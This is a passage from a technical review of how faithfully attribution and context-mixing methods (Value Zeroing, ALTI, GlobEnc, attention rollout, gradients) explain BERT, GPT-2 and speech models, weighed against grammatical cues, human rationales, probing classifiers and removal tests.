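Average precision reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The residual can push the cue down by only one place, however large it is. But if a method always ranks the target first, its average precision can't exceed 0.5 for a single-token cue. Both measures therefore penalize methods for including the residual, which is part of the new representation. The low scores of these methods are weak evidence that they misjudge which other tokens contributed. A fairer comparison would leave the target out for every method.

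This also complicates the explanation based on the feed-forward network. Unlike norms with the residual, Value Zeroing includes the feed-forward network and leaves the target's residual in place. Plain norms omit both the network and the residual but still did fairly well, so the treatment of the residual probably accounts for much of the gap between the first two methods.

Methods that exaggerate differences can also get a higher total score. In the toy layer, cosine distance raises the cue's share from 0.77 to 0.97 without changing the ranking. Exaggeration can't fully explain Value Zeroing's lead in BERT, because Value Zeroing also led on average precision, which depends only on the ranking. Mohebbi and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced cosine distance with Euclidean distance or a distance based on rank correlation.

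Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) repeated the test on RoBERTa in *NormXLogit*, scoring each token by the length of its input vector before the first layer. This score ignores the rest of the sentence, so it doesn't measure context mixing, but its total on the cue was still 0.14 and its average precision 0.35. For comparison, random rankings of a ten-token sentence with one cue token would average 0.10 and 0.29. Rare words tend to have long input vectors, and most of the cues are nouns, which are rarer than words such as "the" and "of".

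Abbasi and colleagues also applied RoBERTa's output layer to the representation at every position and recorded the score it gave to a chosen word. When the chosen word was "plural", the total at layer 7 was 0.28 and the average precision was 0.50, both clearly better than those of any other method they tried, including Value Zeroing. "Plural" is not an answer to any of the sentences. This score presumably identifies the positions that hold information about grammatical number, but it doesn't measure how much of that information reached [MASK].

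For decoders, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, replaced the total score with the reciprocal of the rank of the first cue token, because the total score favors methods that give only positive scores. On this measure, ALTI-Logit matched the cues better than gradients or token removal did in versions of GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. A simpler method that skips the mixing in lower layers did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit did better when the cue was far from the verb, where tracing information back through intermediate positions should help most.

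### Does a correct answer show that the model used the cue?

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model uses the cue, since a model that always preferred "do" before "not" would also get the sentence about Martha right. Accuracy over a whole dataset is better evidence. If half of the correct answers are singular and half plural, a model that ignores number will be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.96 would then mean that the model gets the number from the sentence. If only the cue shows the number, the model must be using the cue.

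But other words in the sentence can carry the same information as the cue. In "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", both "many" and "were" also indicate a plural. Ferrando and colleagues left out two of BLiMP's subject-verb datasets because so many of their sentences have a quantifier such as "many" or "most" before the subject. Mohebbi and colleagues included one of these two among their five datasets. If a model relies on "many" in such a sentence, a faithful score should highlight "many", which may lower its result on the test.

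Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, make a broader objection to BLiMP. In four of its six subject-verb datasets, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun. So a model could solve all six by making the verb agree with the first noun, without any knowledge of sentence structure. A model that looks only at sequences of five words did nearly as well as the neural networks on the four simpler datasets, but far worse than chance on the other two.

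This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that a model has learned grammar. It matters less for attribution, because a model that follows the first-noun rule still uses the word "pictures".

The position of the cue causes more trouble, because in three of the five examples above it is next to the gap or one word away, so a score that always favoured neighbouring words would do well. In the sentence about winning the game, Value Zeroing favoured neighbouring tokens in RoBERTa's first two layers, so its good results in early layers may partly reflect this preference. The published averages combine all five datasets, so they don't show how well the method did when a distracting noun, such as "Martha", was closer to the gap than the cue was.

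Even if the model depends on the cue, the cue need not score highly in every layer. The information that "pictures" is plural could pass to "not" in one layer and from "not" to [MASK] in the next. An accurate score for [MASK] in the second layer would then highlight "not". The test makes more sense for whole-model scores, which should credit "pictures" whatever route its information took. If a method gives a whole-model score near zero to a cue the model depends on, that is evidence against the method.

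### Homophones in speech models

Speech recognition models can be tested on French words whose sound doesn't determine their spelling. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), "livres" sounds exactly like the singular "livre". To spell it correctly, a model has to use the determiner "les", which sounds different from the singular "le".

Mohebbi and colleagues collected 1,000 recordings of such sentences from Common Voice, a public collection of speech. In 720 of them, the spelling of a noun depends on a determiner. In 257, the spelling of a verb depends on a pronoun, and the remaining 23 combine a determiner, a noun and a verb. They kept only recordings for which all five of their models transcribed the cue and the target correctly.

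Two of the models, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, are encoders that turn sound directly into text. In XLSR-53, which has 24 layers, the spoken cue contributed most to the target in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. The same network with random weights gave low, uniform scores in all layers. This is a useful control because a high score for the cue in an untrained network would reflect the design of the network or the method rather than what the model had learned.

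The other three models are versions of Whisper, in which an encoder processes the sound and a decoder writes the text. The decoder can get the grammatical number from the recording or from the word "les" it has just written. In the medium-sized Whisper, the encoder scores were barely above those of an untrained model, except in a few of the last layers, but the written cue contributed strongly within the decoder. Value Zeroing and norms gave largely the same result, while raw attention weights were nearly uniform.

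Mohebbi and colleagues checked these results by removing the cue from the input. Silencing it in the recording greatly reduced the XLSR models' confidence in the correct spelling but hardly affected Whisper's. Whisper's confidence fell when they left the recording intact and replaced the written cue with an "unknown" token. Since either the spoken or the written cue would be enough to determine the spelling, this difference suggests that Whisper relies on the written one. An "unknown" token may also disturb the decoder in other ways, so the contrast between the two conditions is more informative than the size of the drop.

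The homophone study supports the scores better than the BLiMP test alone does, because it compares trained with untrained models and because the scores correctly indicated which version of the cue would matter when removed. However, it tests only one kind of dependency, in sentences that the models already transcribed correctly.

### When several cues are sufficient

Real texts often repeat the same information. One biography that Amirzadeh and colleagues used introduces Ron Masak as an actor and begins the next sentence with "He", before the gap in "much of [MASK] work is in theater". The first name, "actor" and "He" each indicate that the missing word is "his". Grammar doesn't determine which of these cues a model should use, so a plausibility test has no single right answer here. The scores have to be compared with what happens inside the model.

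Amirzadeh and colleagues found the cues with a list of gendered words and counted the person's first and last names as the first two cues. They tested 287 biographies for each number of cues from two to six, or 1,435 in total. BERT predicted the right pronoun in 86.6 percent of cases before fine-tuning and 97.8 percent after it. GPT-2 was less accurate, at 66.7 and 77.9 percent, mainly because it can't use the words after the gap. The analysis covers only examples with correct predictions.

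Fine-tuning strengthened the tendencies that Value Zeroing had found, with BERT drawing mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Value patching tests whether the cues also affect the pronoun that the model chooses:

1. Write a second version of the text with the opposite gender: "Amy Willinsky is an American actress. She began as a stage performer..." The new names have as many tokens as the old ones, so every position still matches.
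2. Run the model on this version and store the value vectors.
3. Run the model on the original text and record the probability $p$ of the correct pronoun.
4. Run the original again, but replace the value vector of one token $j$ in one layer with the stored one. Record the new probability $p^{\neg j}$.
5. The score of token $j$ in that layer is $p - p^{\neg j}$.

Like Value Zeroing, this method leaves the attention weights of the altered layer unchanged. It differs by letting the change pass through the remaining layers to the output and by replacing the original vector with a realistic one instead of zeros. Swapping "actor" for "actress" changes the gender but keeps the profession, so the score measures the effect of gender much more specifically.

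The results agreed with Value Zeroing. Patching the first cue reduced BERT's confidence the most, while patching later cues had the greatest effect on GPT-2. The exception was texts with only two cues, where GPT-2 depended more on the first. In those texts, the cues are the first and last names, and a surname rarely indicates gender, so the exception is due more to a flaw in how the study counts cues than to a change in GPT-2's behavior.

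The agreement between the two methods makes it more likely that the highlighted positions matter to the answer, but it doesn't show that the *words* at those positions were the original source of the information. The second text reverses every cue, so by the upper layers of GPT-2, the stored vector at "She" may also hold information from "Amy" and "actress". If so, patching that vector changes the contribution of all three. Each value vector comes from a single token only in the first layer. Changing one cue at a time in the second text would separate the cues' effects.

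### Rationales marked by people

Outside grammar, researchers usually have to ask people which words matter. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets in which people marked the parts of a text that support an answer. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking factual claims and answering questions about Wikipedia articles. These tasks are closer to practical uses of language models than BLiMP's, and some of the documents are thousands of tokens long.

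These rationales are less clear-cut than grammatical cues. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), ranged from 0.62 for the Wikipedia questions to 0.85 for factual claims. If a film review contains ten phrases of praise, an annotator may mark only two, which is enough to justify the answer but leaves out other phrases a model might use. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected more complete rationales for some of the test texts.

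The instructions given to annotators also shape the rationales. In e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the sentences contradicted each other. If neither sentence settled the truth of the other, they could mark words only in the second. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that annotators for the common-sense questions in CoS-E had to highlight words that justified the correct answer. Those rationales therefore can't explain why a model chose a wrong answer.

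Grammatical cues avoid most of these problems, but both kinds of rationale come from outside the model. If the parser that finds the cues in BLiMP were used as an attribution method, it would get a total score of 1 and an average precision of 1 on the cue test for every model, including an untrained one, without running any of them.

ERASER shows that agreement with people and faithfulness can also diverge in practice. The table compares attention weights from a layer on top of BERT, gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered versions of the text. The first number in each cell, which is closely related to average precision, measures how highly the method ranks the words that people marked. The second is comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's confidence when the top-scored tokens are removed. Higher is better for both.

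| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.385 / 0.142 | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.259 / 0.058 |
| Questions about several sentences (MultiRC) | 0.244 / 0.036 | 0.224 / 0.077 | 0.208 / 0.213 | 0.186 / 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.606 / 0.080 | 0.585 / 0.124 | 0.544 / 0.223 | 0.594 / 0.072 |
| Relations between sentences (e-SNLI) | 0.395 / 0.105 | 0.416 / 0.180 | 0.513 / 0.437 | 0.357 / 0.081 |

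Attention scores matched human rationales best on five of the seven datasets, but had lower comprehensiveness (the drop in the model's confidence when the top-scored words are removed) than gradients and LIME on all seven. On the common-sense questions, random scores matched the human rationales better than LIME did, yet removing LIME's top words reduced the model's confidence three times as much as removing randomly scored ones. Choosing a method by its agreement with people would have ruled out LIME here, even though it best identified the words on which the model's confidence depended.

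Comprehensiveness is also only a proxy for the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. But comprehensiveness depends on how the model behaves, whereas a human rationale would be the same for any model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, since an explanation designed to convince people can do so whether or not it is faithful.

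## Agreement with probing classifiers

The cue test measures how much weight a score puts on "pictures", but not whether information from "pictures" reaches [MASK]. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses probing to check this. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's representations without changing the model. Here it predicts from the vector at [MASK] whether the missing word is singular or plural. Every sentence has the same [MASK] token, so information about number has to come from the other words. If a layer draws more on the cue word, number should be easier to predict from that layer's vector.

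### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

A probe can be accurate because it has memorized the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and training probes to predict those labels from the representations of ELMo, an older language model. A probe with one hidden layer was right 97.3 percent of the time on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones. A linear probe did almost as well on the real labels (97.2 percent) but reached only 71.2 percent on the random ones. The hidden-layer probe's high accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organizes words by part of speech.

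Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn instead. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The more predictable the representations make the labels, the fewer bits she needs. This number of bits is the description length. One way to calculate it is online coding:

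1. Alice sends a small first portion of the labels at full cost, which is $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels that Bob now has.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next portion. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They retrain the probe on everything so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

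If $t_s$ is the number of labels that Bob has after portion $s$, and $p_s$ is the probe trained on them, the total for $S$ portions is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 p_s(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Voita and Titov start with 0.1 percent of the data and roughly double the amount each time. Dividing the cost without a probe by the description length gives the compression:

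$$\text{compression} = \frac{N\log_2 K}{L}$$

A probe that only guesses has a compression of 1. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 sentences and two labels. It compares two representations whose final probes are equally good.

| Sentences | Probability of the right label, first representation | Cost | Probability of the right label, second representation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
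| First 100 | 0.5 | 100 bits | 0.5 | 100 bits |
| Next 300 | 0.8 | 97 bits | 0.6 | 221 bits |
| Last 600 | 0.95 | 44 bits | 0.95 | 44 bits |
| Total | | 241 bits | | 365 bits |

Compression is 1,000/241 = 4.15 for the first representation and 1,000/365 = 2.74 for the second. The second has lower compression because the probe needs more examples to learn the rule from it.

Description length also distinguishes real labels from random ones more reliably than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov probed ELMo's word embeddings, which contain no context, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3 percent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 percent). But the random labels took 302,000 bits to encode, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. For these embeddings, accuracy was misleading in eight of ten probe designs, and description length in none.

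### The experiment with BERT

Mohebbi and colleagues applied online coding to the [MASK] vectors of the BLiMP test sentences, in every layer of BERT before and after fine-tuning. Compression rose with depth, and in the fine-tuned model it jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. The cue word's scores were also higher in these two layers.

Without a probe, encoding one of two labels for each of the 2,138 test sentences takes 2,138 bits. The description length at layer 9 is therefore about 2,138/2.45 = 873 bits, 181 fewer than at layer 8. The jump at layer 4 reduces the length by 164 bits. The two jumps are almost the same size in bits, although the second looks twice as large in compression.

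For each method, Mohebbi and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation across layers between compression and the total score on the cue:

| Method | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Norms | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Norms with residual and normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc, without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| ALTI, without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
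| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Norms with residual | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| DeepLift | −0.97 | −1.00 |

They conclude that when Value Zeroing shows a layer using the cue, that layer's representations encode number better, and that gradient-based scores are unreliable for individual layers.

### Twelve layers and a rising curve

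The correlations are weak evidence for both conclusions. BERT-base has twelve layers, so each correlation comes from only twelve pairs of numbers. Even if the layers were independent, a rough 95 percent interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9 for Value Zeroing's 0.65 and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for the norms' 0.52. The layers are not independent, because each one takes the previous one's output as input. Swapping the scores of two layers that are five layers and four ranks apart would change a correlation by 0.14, more than the gap between the two methods. The fine-tuned model adds little evidence, since it is the same network after further training, tested on the same sentences.

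The rising curve is a more serious problem. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, and Mohebbi and colleagues describe compression as rising monotonically through the layers, so replacing the probe's results with the layer numbers 1 to 12 would produce the same table. A score equal to the layer number would get a perfect 1 without any information about the model, and DeepLift's −1.00 means only that its score for the cue falls at every layer. The jumps at layers 4 and 9 are the better evidence for the hypothesis, but they don't affect any of the correlations.

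It is also doubtful that an accurate layer score should rise with compression at all. The residual connection carries information forward, so a probe measures what [MASK] has accumulated so far, whereas a layer score measures what one layer adds. Consider a six-layer model in which the layers add these amounts of information about number:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
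| Added by the layer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total so far | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.55 |

A layer score that matched the first row exactly would have a rank correlation of −0.83 with the second row. The correlation would be high and positive only if the layers added more and more as the model got deeper. Value Zeroing's correlation of 0.65 shows that its cue scores tend to grow with depth, but it doesn't show that BERT uses the cue more in deeper layers.

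For gradients, a strong negative correlation may even be the right result, because the output should depend less on the cue's position once the information has moved to [MASK]. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in BERT-base with a different method and sentences from Wikipedia. The study erased number from the representation at one position in one layer, then tested whether BERT still preferred the correct verb form. Erasing it at the subject weakened this preference only up to layer 8, and erasing it at [MASK] weakened it only after layer 9. A falling score is therefore no reason to reject gradient times input, although this doesn't prove that the method is accurate in every layer.

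Lasri and colleagues also found that much of the information about the subject's number reaches [MASK] indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped [MASK] from attending to the subject over a range of layers, but by up to 40 points when they stopped every token from doing so. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect. When number reaches [MASK] through another word, the probe improves in that layer, even though an accurate context-mixing score for the cue would be low there.

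### Information that is present but not used

A probe shows that a classifier can extract information from a representation, but not that the model uses it. Lasri and colleagues' linear probes could predict grammatical number from [MASK] almost perfectly by BERT's middle layers, yet erasing number from [MASK] at those layers did not hurt the model's performance. The later layers could presumably recover it from the rest of the sentence.

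Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed the erasure method in *Amnesic Probing* to test directly whether a model uses a property. They train a linear classifier to predict the property from the model's representations, remove the directions the classifier relies on, and repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then compare the model's word predictions after this removal with those it makes when the same number of random directions are removed instead.

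A probe on BERT's final representations correctly predicted whether a word starts a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. But removing this information left BERT's word predictions as accurate as before (94.2 percent, compared with 94.0). Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7. Over six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was about 0.09. This figure is also very uncertain, since six properties are even fewer than twelve layers. Still, phrase boundaries are a clear example of information that a probe can find but the model's last step doesn't need.

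The layers where a model relies most on a piece of information can also differ from those where a probe predicts it best. Elazar and colleagues found that, for masked words, removing part-of-speech information hurt the model most around layer 3 and at layer 12, though probes could predict part of speech accurately only towards the end of the network. The pattern was different for unmasked words.

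These experiments depend on removing one property without damaging others. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of them and found that the original removal method fails this requirement in two. Removing fine-grained parts of speech left word prediction accuracy at 14.6 percent, but removing the same number of random directions left it at 4.9 percent. The result for coarse parts of speech held up.

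Mean projection, a gentler method, removes one direction per label, based on the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for the rest. With this method, removing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered accuracy to 65.4 percent, while random removal left it at 93.9 percent. Lasri and colleagues used the older method, but as a check they also removed the verb-number directions from noun vectors. This did not harm the model, so general damage probably doesn't explain their results.

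Memorization is also a concern in the BERT experiment. The probe can't memorize a label for [MASK], but BLiMP's templates reuse nouns, so if the vector at [MASK] retains a trace of "museums", the probe could learn that this word goes with "plural". A control task could give each cue noun a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels. The results would need careful interpretation, because representations also encode word identity, and a probe that extracts it well will do well on random labels too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5 percent on random labels and so appeared the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

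### Sharper comparisons

The study of French homophones partly avoids the problem of a steadily rising curve. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to predict number from the representation of the spoken target word. In both XLSR models, accuracy spiked in the middle layers, notably at layer 10, which was also one of the layers where the cue contributed most in XLSR-53. In the encoder of Whisper medium, accuracy jumped at layer 20, where the cue's otherwise low score also rose. The study compares the curves by eye and gives no correlation coefficient, but two curves are less likely to peak at the same layer by chance than to share a trend.

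The same study shows why probes need an untrained model for comparison. Probes on Whisper's decoders were almost perfect, but they were also very accurate when the decoder had random weights. The decoder's input includes the written words, so a probe can identify "livres" as plural even if the network has learned nothing.

For BERT, the simplest improvement would be to compare each layer's score with the number of bits that layer saves over the previous one, so that the comparison reflects the jumps at layers 4 and 9. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) already plots probe accuracy as the gain over the previous layer, to compare how different designs retrieve information from long texts.

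Conditional probing is a more careful version of the same idea. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give one probe a baseline together with the representation and another probe the baseline alone. The difference in performance measures what the representation adds. They used word embeddings as the baseline and found that RoBERTa keeps the remaining information about parts of speech into much deeper layers than ordinary probes had suggested. To match a layer score, the baseline would be the [MASK] vector from the layer below:

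$$\text{gain}_\ell = \mathrm{Perf}\big([x^{\ell-1};\,x^\ell]\big) - \mathrm{Perf}\big([x^{\ell-1};\,0]\big)$$

Here Perf is the probe's performance, such as its negative description length. Even this gain doesn't measure context mixing alone, because the feed-forward network can make number easier to extract from information that [MASK] already had.

Comparing sentences within a layer would remove the effect of depth. Researchers could test whether, at layer 4, the probe's confidence in the correct number rises most in sentences where "pictures" or another cue gets a high score. This would replace twelve data points with 2,138 per layer. The probe might still gain confidence by recognizing the type of sentence, since the test combines five datasets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by shuffling the real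 labels among representations from the same position in a text, so that a control probe can use only position. Shuffling "singular" and "plural" within each BLiMP dataset would similarly limit a control probe to sentence type.

Instead of using a probe, researchers can measure how value patching affects the model's answer, as Amirzadeh and colleagues did. Value patching, like Value Zeroing, gives a result for each token in each layer, so researchers could compare the two sets of scores sentence by sentence, without assuming that the model uses the cue in the layer where a classifier does best.

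## Faithfulness tests and their results

Value patching changes one vector inside the model, so it suits tests of layer scores. Whole-model scores describe the input words, so researchers usually test them by altering the text. If a method is faithful, removing the highest-scored words should reduce the model's confidence the most.

### Two tests based on removing words

A blank-out score measures the effect of one token at a time. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the right answer $y$ for the text $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same text with an "unknown" token in place of token $i$, then

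$$b_i = p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid x_{\setminus i})$$

The test ranks the tokens by blank-out score and by attribution score, and compares the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for random ones.

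Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the measures in ERASER, remove several tokens together. Let $f$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text, $r_k$ the top-scored $k$ percent of the tokens and $K$ a set of removal sizes. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big[f(x) - f(x\setminus r_k)\big], \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big[f(x) - f(r_k)\big]$$

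High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as faithful.

The two designs can rank the same two methods differently. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model fills the gap in "Pictures of Martha [MASK] rare" with "are" instead of "is", with a probability of 0.95.

| Token | Probability of "are" without it | Blank-out score | Rank by blank-out | Rank by method A | Rank by method B |
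|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pictures" | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "of" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "rare" | 0.94 | 0.01 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| "Martha" | 0.97 | −0.02 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6 for method A and 2 for method B, so the correlations are 0.4 and 0.8. Method B scores higher although it ranks "of" above "Pictures". Rank correlation penalises that mistake as much as any other swap of neighbours, even though the two blank-out scores differ by 0.55.

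Removing or keeping the top one and two tokens gives the opposite verdict:

| Fall in the probability of "are" | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the top token | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Without the top two | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| **Comprehensiveness** | **0.525** | **0.375** |
| With only the top token | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| With only the top two | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Sufficiency** | **0.075** | **0.235** |

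### Rollout on a small model

Abnar and Zuidema used blank-out scores to test rollout and flow on their verb-number model, which has six layers and representations of only 128 dimensions. For 2,000 sentences, they correlated the blank-out scores with the input tokens' scores for the classification token, whose final representation feeds the classifier. The table shows the average correlations at each layer.

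| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, both methods are far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer scores 0.69, which is almost as good as either method. For this model, combining six layers was therefore only slightly better than using the first layer alone, although nobody would have known in advance which layer to use.

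The first column also shows how much one token can matter in this test. In layer 1, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only in that they give half the total to the classification token itself, to represent the residual connection. The other tokens stay in the same order, so the drop in correlation from 0.69 to 0.32 comes entirely from the change in the classification token's rank.

The correlations were much lower on a larger pre-trained model. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 100 sentences from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. They compared the scores with gradients instead of blank-out scores. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. On the small model, the correlations with gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

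### Gradients as the standard

Researchers at the time commonly compared scores with gradients, partly because gradients take little compute. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists gradients, human reasoning and changes in predicted probabilities among the things researchers have assumed to be the ground truth.

The GlobEnc paper used this standard for its main results. Modarressi and colleagues multiplied several kinds of layer score across BERT's layers and correlated the results with gradient times input, where each token's score was the length of the product vector. Besides SST-2, they used MNLI, where the model decides how two sentences relate, and HateXplain, a set of posts for detecting hate speech.

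| Layer score, combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual counted as half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms with residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms with residual and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
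| GlobEnc (both normalizations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row is the original attention rollout, whose agreement with gradients on SST-2 is slightly below chance. Replacing the fixed half with a measured share raises the correlation by 0.43, and using norms as well raises it much further. Combining the layers also raises the correlation on SST-2, from 0.41 for GlobEnc's last-layer score alone to 0.77 after rollout.

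These results show what makes a score resemble gradient times input. They can't show that GlobEnc is more faithful than gradient times input, which is the standard here and would score a perfect 1 whatever its faults. Any improvement on gradients would lower a method's score. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* adds that different versions of gradient scores disagree considerably, so the result depends on which version serves as the standard.

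### ALTI and the choice of layer score

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI with comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead. They removed 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens. Their formula divides the sum by 6, although there are five percentages and removing nothing can't lower the model's confidence. The highest possible comprehensiveness is therefore about 0.67, and ALTI's 0.317 on SST-2 corresponds to an average fall in confidence of 0.48 over the four nonzero removals.

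The table gives their results for BERT on SST-2, on IMDB's longer film reviews, and on verb number. Each cell shows comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Gradient norm | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
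| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI also led on RoBERTa and DistilBERT. On Yelp customer reviews, the paper reports ALTI's comprehensiveness on BERT as 0.255 in one table and 0.221 in another. Both figures are about twice the 0.111 of Integrated Gradients. The paper doesn't compare the methods with a random ranking, so it doesn't show how far the weaker ones are above chance.

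Rollout came last on verb number, although the sentences come from the same collection that Abnar and Zuidema used, so the task alone can't explain why rollout did well in 2020. The models differ more than the task does. Abnar and Zuidema used a small network trained only for this task, while this experiment used BERT, a pre-trained model that puts much of its attention on separators and punctuation. But the two experiments also use different tests, and BERT sees the words after the verb, so the choice of model may not fully explain the different results.

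Ferrando and colleagues isolated the effect of the layer scores by using rollout to combine layers in every test and changing only the scores it multiplies. On SST-2 with BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.134 for norms with the residual and first normalization, 0.300 for ALTI with Euclidean distance, and 0.317 for ALTI with Manhattan distance. Most of ALTI's advantage over norms therefore comes from measuring a token vector's distance from the output instead of the vector's length.

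The same experiment casts more doubt on gradients as a standard, because adding the second normalization to norms greatly improved agreement with gradients but made little difference to how well the scores predicted the effect of removing words. In the GlobEnc paper, the addition raised the correlation with gradients on SST-2 from −0.21 to 0.77. In the ALTI paper, the corresponding rise in comprehensiveness was only from 0.134 to 0.174, and comprehensiveness fell slightly on verb number, from 0.273 to 0.251.

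### Value Zeroing and the blank-out test on BERT

Mohebbi and colleagues returned to blank-out scores to test Value Zeroing on BERT. For their BLiMP sentences, they calculated the probability of the correct word as if it and the foil were the only two options. They combined the layer scores by rollout. The gradient-based scores needed no combining because they were computed directly for the input tokens.

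| Method | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times input | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Norms with residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Norms with residual and first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
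| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Value Zeroing scores highest, but it beats DeepLift by only 0.02 in the fine-tuned model, and the table gives no margins of error. Attention rollout does slightly worse than random scores, although it reached 0.71 in the same kind of test on the small model. Both experiments concern grammatical number, so a method can do well on one Transformer and poorly on another even when the tasks are similar.

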